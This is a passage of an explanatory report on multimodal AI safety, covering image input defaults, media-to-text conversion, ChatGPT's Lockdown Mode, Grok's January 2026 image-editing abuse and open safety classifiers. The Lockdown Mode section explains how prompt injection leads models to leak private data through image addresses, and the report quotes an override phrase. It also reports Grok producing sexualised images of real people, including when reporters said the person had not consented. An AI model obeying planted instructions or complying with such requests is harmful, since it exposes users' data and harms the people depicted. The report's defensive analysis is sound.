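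The argument for accepting images, audio and video by default is convenience, since most people who load a vision model want to use it for vision, and a server that rejects pictures looks broken to them. If every tutorial includes the flag that turns these inputs on, operators will copy it without thinking, and an off-by-default setting will protect few people. Dynamo's launch scripts for multimodal models make the flag easy to copy. Dynamo's flag is also coarse, since it turns on images, audio and video together, while vLLM's limits can admit one image and no video.

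Turning off image, audio and video input by default seems the better choice, mainly because operators who need it would notice and could enable it once with one flag. vLLM already disables other risky features by default, including precomputed embeddings, access to local files and tools that run code. Given the flaws found in 2026, it should arguably treat images from strangers the same way.

### Converting media to text first

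An operator can also keep a text-only main model and still accept images and recordings by converting them to text before they reach it. Scanned pages go through text recognition, photos through a captioning model, and recordings through speech-to-text.

The main advantage is that an ordinary text filter can check the converted text. In the earlier example of two cleaning products, text recognition would read the labels, and a text classifier could then connect the product names with the question about mixing them. Switching off images would also avoid the risk, but users couldn't get help with images of the bottles.

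*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ECSO, a safety method in which a model reviews its own answer and, if the answer seems harmful, replaces the image with a caption and answers again from the text. Later work has been less encouraging, as captions made one model safer and another less safe in the VLSBench test described earlier. Drift correction is a newer alternative that keeps the image.

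Conversion loses information, and how much depends on the task. Text recognition works well for a typed letter but badly for a chart whose meaning is in the lengths of its bars, and it may scramble a form whose boxes give the words their meaning. Captioning models often don't receive the user's question, so a caption may omit what the user needs. If someone photographs a rash and asks whether it is spreading, a caption such as "a red mark on a forearm" doesn't give the main model the information to answer. Giving the captioning model the question helps, but then it does most of the visual reasoning and the main model adds little. In a transcript, a sarcastic remark can look sincere. Checking the transcript of a live conversation also raises timing problems, which ChatGPT Voice has to solve.

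Conversion also moves several risks without removing them:

- The converter has to open the untrusted file. The recording that expanded to 14.9 GB did so on vLLM's own transcription route, so a speech-to-text converter running on vLLM would have had exactly this problem. The operator can limit the damage by running the converter on a separate machine, with no access to the internal network, no stored passwords and a strict memory limit.
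- Planted instructions survive. If a picture contains the sentence "Ignore your previous instructions", text recognition delivers it to the main model as text. A filter now has a chance to catch it, but the model can still follow it. A captioning model can also follow the instruction itself and write a misleading caption.
- The converter may see something different from what a person sees. OSV's *CVE-2026-12491* describes how vLLM mishandled the rotation and transparency data in some images, so that a model could misread the picture. GitLab's list includes a similar flaw in audio, where vLLM's way of merging several channels into one produced a different sound from the one that people hear on ordinary speakers.

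The third problem also complicates human review, since a moderator who opens the original file may find nothing wrong with it. Operators can reduce the problem by first converting every file to one simple format, with rotation applied and transparency flattened, and then giving that same copy to the converter, any safety classifier and the human reviewer.

The usefulness of a converter depends mostly on what users send. If they send letters and invoices, text recognition preserves nearly all the useful content and gives the operator text to check. If they mostly ask about photos, a converter loses much of the benefit of accepting images while leaving much of the risk, so the operator should either accept images and inspect them or switch them off.

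### Who loses when images are off

Switching off images affects some users far more than others. A sighted user who cannot attach a photo of a letter can usually type out the important part, but a blind user may need the model to read the letter or identify what is in a tin. Disabling images can remove that user's main reason to use the product.

Switching off images also makes things harder for people with scanned documents, because many court papers, medical records and older official forms exist only as pictures of pages. A scanned PDF can look like a text file to its owner, but software that extracts text may find none in it. If an application then passes on an empty document, the model may answer as though it had read it, which is worse than an error. Switching off audio similarly affects people who have difficulty typing, although they can often use dictation on their own phone or computer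 instead.

The operator can still offer these users text recognition for documents while refusing photos, or allow images only for signed-in users whose uploads go through stricter checks. At a minimum, the application should warn users before they upload that it cannot open pictures, in text a screen reader can read aloud, and suggest another way to get help. The operator should also count how many people try to send an image and fail, because users who give up and leave do not complain.

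## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: blocking web images to stop data theft

Lockdown Mode, an optional security setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT, deals mainly with outgoing traffic. It restricts images that ChatGPT fetches from the web, because every fetch sends a request to someone else's server and that request can contain private information. Users can still upload pictures and generate new ones.

Lockdown Mode is a defence against data theft by prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model processes, such as a web page or image, to try to redirect the model.

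### How displaying an image can leak data

When a chat assistant shows a picture from the web, software outside the model fetches it. *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) describes how this worked in ChatGPT with GPT-4. The model wrote the picture's address into its answer as text, and the front end (the app or web page the user sees) automatically requested the picture from that address and displayed it.

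A web address can contain data, and the address of a search results page often includes the search words. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly record the addresses people request. If an attacker gets a model to write private text into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read that text in the server's records once the address is requested.

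Suppose a user has connected an assistant to their email and asks it to summarise a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The model reads the page together with the user's request and may follow the planted instructions as if the user had written them. If it does, it looks up a detail in the user's email and writes an image address that includes it. When the app requests the image, the detail reaches the attacker. The summary may contain nothing private, and the user may see nothing wrong.

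*Trust No AI* (2024) lists 11 products that had the flaw, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, gives a history. The blogger reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. In May of that year Microsoft set a browser rule that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images. In December OpenAI instead had ChatGPT's front end check with an OpenAI service whether each image was safe to load. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI security, called this "a bit weird" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites. At first, ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked the check.

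A case from June 2026 shows that browser rules can fail too. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, researchers at the security company Varonis found that one click on a malicious link could make Microsoft's workplace assistant search the victim's mailbox and files and send out the results inside an image address. The attack bypassed a browser rule of the same type Microsoft had used in Bing Chat. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists emails and authentication codes among the data at risk and reports that Microsoft has patched the flaw.

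### What ChatGPT checks by default

ChatGPT defends against these leaks even when Lockdown Mode is off. OpenAI chose not to rely on a list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere, which is also a weakness of vLLM's allowlist. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

Before ChatGPT automatically loads an image or page, OpenAI checks whether its exact address is already public. A crawler that has no access to users' conversations builds an index of public web addresses, much as a search engine does. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. An address that the model has just composed from someone's email will almost certainly not be there. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the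 conversation.

Embrace The Red describes this as a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Small amounts of information can still leak, and the check works only where OpenAI's developers remember to use it.

### What Lockdown Mode restricts

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The extension includes the free tier, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection*.

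Personal users turn the mode on in their security settings and can turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, an administrator creates a role with Lockdown Mode and assigns people to it. The table summarises the effects described in OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or retrieve them from the web |
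| Web browsing | Saved (cached) pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Deep research, which compiles reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Users cannot let generated code access the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
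| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose |
| Uploaded images and other files | Still available |
| Image generation | Still available |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

OpenAI does not describe the image restriction precisely. A June entry in its *Release Notes* (2026) mentions restricting "some web-derived image support", which suggests that certain web images may still appear. Perhaps these are images OpenAI has already cached, since showing them would not require a request to an outside server.

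### Why uploads and generated images stay

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as needing both a source and a sink, two terms from security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page with planted instructions. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to a third party.

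A web image is a sink because displaying it means contacting a server that an attacker may control. An uploaded photo goes from the user to OpenAI, so it gives an attacker no new way to receive data, but it can still be a source because it can contain written instructions. A generated image comes from OpenAI's model, so displaying it doesn't require contacting a third-party website.

Lockdown Mode treats web pages the same way. ChatGPT can still use a cached copy of a page, including any instructions planted in it, but OpenAI says this sends no live request outside its controlled network, so the page's owner never receives a web address containing private text.

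Willison (2026) attributes the same danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these stops the theft. Cutting off private data would mean disconnecting email and documents, and cutting off untrusted content would rule out most web pages and many uploads. Willison argues that the way to send data out is by far the easiest of the three to remove while keeping the assistant useful.

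### A fixed rule compared with a detector

OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain features. A deterministic control gives the same result whatever the content is. If the app never requests web images, no instruction in the content can change that, because no model decides whether a request looks suspicious. A classifier, by contrast, judges each request and is sometimes wrong.

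Repeated attempts make the difference larger. Suppose a detector catches 99% of planted instructions and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent. A service may block an attacker after the first few, but attackers can also change the wording until something works. According to OpenAI, detectors that screen incoming content usually miss fully developed attacks, which now resemble the deception that fraudsters use on people. Recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI cites an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was written like an ordinary workplace message and succeeded in 50% of tests with one particular user request.

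A model's own resistance can also depend heavily on wording. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), researchers gave models a secret to protect, then showed them content designed to extract it. The leak rate for gpt-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 0% to 100% when the researchers presented the same leak as something else. Five of the six models tested showed the same weakness.

The ChatGPT product did much better, with no leaks in 48 valid trials. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they do not say which safeguard was responsible. Even if all 48 trials were independent and equally difficult, the true leak rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That rate may be acceptable for everyday information but not for highly confidential information, such as plans for an unannounced merger.

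A fixed rule that blocks all web images would stop every leak through those images, but its false positive rate would be 100% because it would also block every harmless image. This is a good reason to make the rule optional.

A fixed rule also fails when the software leaves open a route that the rule was supposed to close. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found such a route around Lockdown Mode and could extract sensitive data. OpenAI patched it on its servers, so users had nothing to install. Unlike a detector's errors, such a gap can let an attack through every time until someone finds the gap, but one repair can then close it for everyone.

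### What can still go wrong

Planted instructions can still reach ChatGPT in cached pages and uploaded files, and OpenAI says they can still make an answer wrong. For example, a supplier could hide a sentence in its quotation telling ChatGPT to rate its offer the best. A user who uploads several quotations to compare might then get bad advice, even though no data has left the conversation. Some products also scan for planted instructions, including Claude's computer use feature, which checks screenshots.

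Connected apps are another gap. In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app, because some work depends on them. OpenAI's advice to administrators depends on who can see the result of an action:

- It recommends against using untrusted apps at all, and against letting trusted apps write anything that a malicious person might be able to see. A comment on a public page could carry private text out just as an image address can.
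- It advises caution with trusted apps whose changes only trusted people can see.
- It considers reading from trusted apps less risky as a way for data to escape, although the app can still supply the private data that an attacker wants.

The mode also does not change how ChatGPT's memory works. If planted text got into memory during a protected chat, it might still affect a later chat in which the user had turned the mode off. OpenAI says the mode does not guarantee that data cannot leak.

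### Changes since June 2026

The list of restricted features is almost the same in December as it was in June, but ChatGPT itself has changed. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that handles longer tasks across connected apps and files, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). The Lockdown Mode help page mentions agent mode but not Work, so administrators should test what Work can do for a person with a Lockdown role. On the same day, OpenAI released a desktop app that combines Chat, Work and Codex. Users who turn on Lockdown Mode may assume it covers the whole app, but it does not restrict Codex's network access.

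Since August, a member with several ordinary roles has a permission if any one of those roles grants it. ChatGPT applies Lockdown Mode's restrictions separately, so another role cannot override them.

Company documents have become harder to use with Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's help page, searching an index prepared in advance can send fewer outgoing requests than querying a service live. But in October, OpenAI retired the connectors that let administrators copy company documents into ChatGPT for indexing in advance, and it now directs them to live apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams. Administrators may therefore have to choose between giving protected staff live access to documents and having them upload files by hand.

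### Who should give up the features

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* sums up the main objection, which is that the mode turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research but cannot stop injections. That is true of injections, but limiting the damage is a reasonable goal when detection is unreliable. OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because it expects some customers to deceive the worker. However, Lockdown Mode limits only data theft. For a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT's summary of a contract, a planted instruction that hides a clause could be worse than a leak.

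The loss of features is a stronger objection. People who use ChatGPT to research and complete tasks online would lose much of what they pay for, though those who use it to draft text and discuss uploaded files would hardly notice most of the restrictions. OpenAI replies that most users do not need the mode, which it designed for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Willison quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as saying the trade-off is worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

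OpenAI gives little evidence that users without Lockdown Mode are safe enough. It says that most attacks it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses to cooperate, and that the address check deals with the rest, but it gives no rates for either. Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined attackers. A determined attacker is unlikely to target an ordinary user, but instructions planted on a public web page can affect anyone whose assistant opens it.

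Whether someone needs Lockdown Mode probably depends more on what they have connected to ChatGPT than on their job title. Someone with a linked mailbox has more to lose than an executive who only asks for help with wording. The person with the mailbox could leave Lockdown Mode on and turn it off for individual chats that need live browsing. That is safe only if those chats have no access to email, private files or saved memories, because the attack requires both private data and a way to send it out.

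## Grok's image editing in January 2026: withdrawing a feature already in use

In January 2026, the social network X had to restrict Grok's image feature in a hurry, while people were using it to make hundreds of thousands of pictures a day. OpenAI, by contrast, had designed Lockdown Mode in advance and left it off for most users. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. On 29 December 2025, X began letting users edit photos already on the network by describing the change they wanted. Many asked Grok to put real women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok complied.

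PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) lists, from a later court case, several ways users could reach the feature. They could mention the Grok account in a reply to someone's post, and the account would publish the edited picture publicly. They could also choose "Edit image with Grok" on any picture, which opened Grok inside X, or use Grok's website, grok.com, or its phone app.

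Users could easily edit a stranger's photo by replying to the post and mentioning Grok. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover all kinds of requests, at least a quarter of which were for images.

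### How many images Grok made

The Grok account posted its pictures publicly, so outsiders could count them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The surge began when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times journalists used one AI model to find which of 525,000 images contained women and another to judge whether those were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

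The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of people who were probably children. It then scaled these counts up to an estimated total of 4.6 million images:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualised images

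101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

The second figure is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's overall share is higher than the newspaper's partly because it also counted men and children, and it treated any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Both counts used only the finished pictures, so neither can show how many of the people were real or had agreed to the edit.

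Other sites offered similar tools on a much smaller scale. Researcher Genevieve Oh counted the Grok account's output over 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. The five other leading sites averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*.

### 9 January: a restriction by surface and payment

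On 9 January the Grok account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers". TechSpot (2026) reports that the restriction applied only when free users replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site and in the X app, and the standalone Grok app was unchanged.

This rule depended on where someone used Grok and whether they paid, and neither is a strong sign of whether an edit is abusive. The argument for requiring payment was that X could more easily identify subscribers who misused the feature. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying someone helps only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photos users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified. The UK prime minister's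 spokesperson said the change simply turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

Restricting the feature to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, Conger and colleagues report, because most users do not pay. Such a rule can give engineers time to build something better, but paying users can still make the same images.

### 14 January: restrictions by content and country

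Five days later X announced further rules, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. X would also block all users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The table shows what each restriction depended on and what it left open.

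| Restriction | Depended on | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January: no image requests from free users in replies to Grok | Surface, payment | Subscribers; editing elsewhere on X; Grok's own website and app |
| 14 January: the Grok account does not edit real people into revealing clothing | Content, surface | Every route except the Grok account; clothing that the rule did not count as revealing |
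| 14 January: no generated images of real people in revealing clothing where illegal | Content, country, surface | Users in other countries; Grok's own website and app |

As X worded them, the ban on editing covered "the Grok account", while the block by country covered both that account and Grok inside X. X did not mention Grok's own website or app in either.

Blocking by country also does not protect people from users in countries where the feature still works. Someone in a country with no such law could still make a picture of a woman in Britain and post it where her colleagues would see it.

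### Tests after the new rules

Journalists began testing the restrictions almost immediately. According to TechSpot, The Verge found that people in the UK, where the country block applied, could still use free accounts on X's apps and websites to undress photos of real women, often just by rewording the request. According to PPC Land, The Guardian reported on 16 January that it had made short videos of real women stripping to bikinis and published them on X without any apparent moderation. X's announcement had mentioned only images. Operators of vLLM can leave the same gap by setting the image limit to zero and leaving video on.

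The most systematic test came from Reuters, which described it in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and each other. They asked the Grok chatbot to put the people into sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and often said that the person had not consented. They did not ask for nudity or explicit sex acts. The results appear in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the story:

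| Dates | Requests | Grok complied |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance. Only seven of the 24 failures came with a message that the request was inappropriate. Others produced a generic error, no response or a picture of someone else, so some may not have been refusals.

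The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every one. This shows that a general-purpose chatbot could already refuse such requests reliably in January 2026, though it doesn't show which safeguard stopped them.

The public part of the problem shrank. Reuters found that the Grok account on X no longer produced as many of the images. Conger and colleagues also found that it largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

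### xAI's account and the Dutch court

xAI set out its own version in a Dutch court case. Its lawyers said that around 4 January the company had added input filters that reject requests for sexualised content involving minors. On 20 January it had strengthened its safeguards against nude images and against altering existing photos. These measures covered Grok inside X and the chatbot on grok.com, according to PPC Land, but the court record was less clear about the standalone app. The lawyers said they "categorically reject any suggestion" that these services or the Grok account still allowed intimate images of real people without consent.

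Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, brought the case. On 9 March it uploaded a photo of a real person and obtained a video of that person in a sexualised scene, without any check on consent. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that xAI and X sent their denial the same day. The judge concluded there was reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked.

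The judge also noticed that xAI contradicted itself by arguing both that Grok could no longer generate sexual images of children and that nobody could guarantee this completely. xAI admitted that it had not tested requests mentioning a child's age, because such a test would itself be illegal. This makes a filter's recall hard to measure, but the court found the lack of testing inconsistent with xAI's claim to certainty.

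On 26 March the Amsterdam court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It also prohibited X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continue. Each of the three companies involved faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. xAI argued that the users who write the requests are responsible, but the court rejected this because xAI controls what Grok can do. The order is preliminary, so it does not finally settle who is liable.

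Offlimits (2026) argues that the order in practice applies worldwide. Grok does not check where the person in a photo lives, so xAI cannot comply by blocking only users in the Netherlands. If that reading is right, blocking users by country cannot satisfy a law that protects a country's residents unless the operator also knows where the person in the photo lives.

### Investigations and new laws by December 2026

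Governments had reacted before the Dutch case began. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, announced an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Ireland's data protection authority opened one in February. In March, three Tennessee teenagers and the city of Baltimore filed lawsuits.

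The UK and EU investigations remain unfinished. In an October 2026 update, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before any final decision. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the European investigation as still open on 3 December. By then, X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and none of them mentioned Grok as a risk.

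The law has also covered some services better than others. Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of images in the standalone Grok service, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. Ofcom says that xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, still agreed in January to block pictures of real people in revealing clothing in the standalone service, and later stopped UK users from generating pornography with it. Ofcom gives no figures for how well these restrictions work. The EU's Digital Services Act covers Grok inside X but may not cover separate undressing apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

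Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), companies may not sell a system designed for this, or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. Businesses and other professional users are also banned from using a system to create such content. The rule on reasonable measures matters most for a general image generator like Grok, because its developer can say that it never intended such use.

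Fines under the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Days before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

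### One check for every surface

X's first restriction failed largely because engineers applied it to only one of the four routes into the system. Suppose, to simplify, that each route lets a user edit a photo, generate a new picture or make a video. Rules written separately for each route then have to work for all 12 combinations. The 9 January rule covered at most three of them, and only for free users.

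The company needs to write a check only once if the check runs where every route calls the image generator. The check also covers routes the company adds later, as long as they use the same generator. If video comes from a different model, that model needs the same check.

A shared check may lack information that only the surface has, such as whether the user is editing someone else's post or whether the result will appear in public. Each surface therefore has to pass these details along, and it can still apply stricter rules of its own. A fault in the shared check also affects every route, so if it fails open, abusive requests can get through on all of them at once.

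xAI said its measures of 20 January applied to both Grok inside X and grok.com, yet a week later the chatbot complied with 29 of the 43 requests from Reuters. Covering every route would not have been enough, because the filters themselves must have missed many bad requests. An operator therefore needs to test whether requests from every route reach the check and, separately, how many bad requests the check catches.

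### Switching editing off or filtering it

Dave Willner, who has worked in content moderation for nearly two decades, argues in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) that a narrow filter was easy to build. He describes making one in about an hour from real requests on X. It flags requests to undress or sexualise people in existing photos, including indirect requests and those in several languages, but not requests for fictional characters. The classifier behind it has 9 billion parameters and takes under 200 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card, so cost and delay would not have been serious obstacles.

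Willner's evidence is too weak to fully support the conclusion. Willner co-founded the company that makes the tool, gives no recall or false positive rate, and had not tested the filter on a second set of requests. The examples also came from a period when, as Willner notes, users were hardly disguising what they wanted. Once a filter blocks them, some will change their wording, as The Verge's test showed. A filter that checks only the text also cannot tell how old the person in the photo is. Bouchaud found teenagers who had posted their own photos with innocent requests, and other users then asked Grok to sexualise them. Checking the photo and the finished picture as well, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Images, would help.

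CCDH's estimates give a rough idea of what each choice would have cost over those 11 days, with about 3 million sexualised images and 1.6 million others. Suppose a filter had caught 95% of the sexualised requests and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest:

| Choice | Sexualised images still made | Other images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | 0 | 1.6 million |
| Filter with 95% recall | 150,000 | 32,000 |
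| Filter with 99% recall | 30,000 | 32,000 |

The filter with 95% recall would have allowed about ten other images for every sexualised one it let through, and with 99% recall it would have allowed about 50. The real ratios would depend on how many users gave up after a refusal and how many tried again.

Even the better of these filters would have let through thousands of sexualised images a day, some of them of children. Switching off image input can shut out blind users, but most people lose very little if they can't edit photos on a social network for a few weeks. X would have done better to switch editing off everywhere in the first days of January and restore it only after testing a filter on requests its designers had not seen.

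The company could also have kept part of the feature. If Grok had generated pictures only from text, users could not have given it a private person's photo to alter, though they could still have asked for a celebrity by name. Blocking edits to images in other people's posts would have stopped the most common kind of reply without requiring any judgement about content, but users could still have saved a stranger's photo and uploaded it again.

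Neither choice removes existing pictures. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, the day after X announced its new rules. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that even after X deleted a post, the picture remained available at its own web address. An operator that withdraws an image feature therefore also has to find the images it produced and delete both the posts and the stored files.

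## Open safety classifiers for images and how to route requests through them

A service that keeps its image features on needs a program that judges whether each request is safe. Operators can rent one from a cloud provider. OpenAI keeps its image monitor private, but several companies publish safety classifiers that anyone, including attackers, can download and test as often as they like.

### Inputs, policy, label and score

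Most open safety classifiers are language models fine-tuned to decide whether content breaks a set of rules. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the classifier Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU. It can judge a user's message, including any images, or the main model's reply. It writes "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with codes for the kinds of harm it found.

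The codes refer to a written policy. Meta trained the classifier on 14 categories, most of them from the industry consortium MLCommons's list of hazards. Category S6, for example, covers replies that give specialised medical, legal or financial advice, or that "indicate dangerous activities or objects are safe".

A policy fixed in training doesn't suit every product. A pharmacy's assistant, for example, has to discuss medicines. Newer classifiers therefore take the policy as input along with the content. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) documents a classifier with 4 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 3 and released in June. The classifier accepts a message, one image, a reply and a custom policy. In NVIDIA's example, a question about supplements for lowering cholesterol is unsafe under the default policy but safe under one that allows general health advice. The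 classifier labels the message and the reply separately, so an operator can deliver a refusal and still record that the request was harmful.

The SingGuard Team's *SingGuard* (2026) describes a similar family of models from the Chinese company Ant Group. In its slower mode, SingGuard compares the content with each rule in turn. It may label a risk safe if no current rule covers it, so an operator who forgets a rule may get no warning. In the researchers' tests with changing rules, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

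A label hides how close the decision was. An operator can recover this from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words before it writes one of them:

score = P(unsafe) ÷ (P(safe) + P(unsafe))

In an invented example where "safe" has a probability of 0.45 and "unsafe" has 0.30, the score is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.4. The model would write "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.35 would flag the item. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the score that 95% of a sample of harmless requests fall below. This gives a false positive rate of about 5%, as long as later traffic resembles the sample.

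Some developers train classifiers to produce a graded score directly. SafeAtlas Guard, introduced in *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), assigns a probability to each of five risk levels. Its score is the probability-weighted average level, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. For example, if the probabilities for levels 1 to 5 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the average is 1.8 and the score is 100 × (1.8 − 1) ÷ 4 = 20.

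Small differences in such a score mean little. People who compared pairs of items agreed with the order of the scores 97% of the time when the scores differed by at least 50 points. When the scores differed by less than 5 points, people agreed with the order only 34% of the time and saw no difference in risk 38% of the time.

### Why one classifier has to read both halves

Zhang and colleagues use a mild example, a photo of a dish and a question about it:

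| | "What is in this dish?" | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Photo of spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

As with the photo of two cleaning products, neither the image nor the text in the one unsafe combination is harmful alone. An operator who runs separate text and image classifiers, and blocks a request when either flags it, will therefore let this one through. Making the image classifier flag spoiled food would block people who want to know whether their dinner has gone off.

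To test whether a model's internal vectors contain the information a classifier needs here, the researchers assembled groups of four like the one in the table. A classifier that uses only the picture must give both questions about the spoiled dish the same score, so it can rank the unsafe one first in at most half of the groups. The same limit applies to a classifier that uses only the words.

The researchers then trained probes, which are very small classifiers that read a larger model's internal vectors. Probes on vectors that combined the picture and question ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2-2.2B. When the model processed the picture and question separately and the probe received both results, the figures were 93.0% and 85.9%. An operator can therefore encode the picture and question separately without losing much accuracy,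 as long as a single classifier uses both to make the decision.

Common measures can hide this weakness. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one, with a tie counting as half. In the table, a classifier that ignored the question would rank the unsafe case above both fresh-food cases and tie it with the other spoiled-food case:

(1 + 1 + ½) ÷ 3 = 5/6, or about 0.83

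A classifier can score well on some public benchmarks without reading the question that accompanies the image. Zhang and colleagues examined five benchmarks and could predict the labels in all of them from the image alone. On VLGuard, which developers often use to test image classifiers, simple colour statistics reached an AUROC of 0.989.

### How the open models compare

Meta's own figures for Llama Guard 4 are modest. On replies to prompts with one image, its recall is 41% and its false positive rate is 9%. With several images, the figures are 61% and 9%, and for English text they are 69% and 11%.

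Most outside comparisons report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

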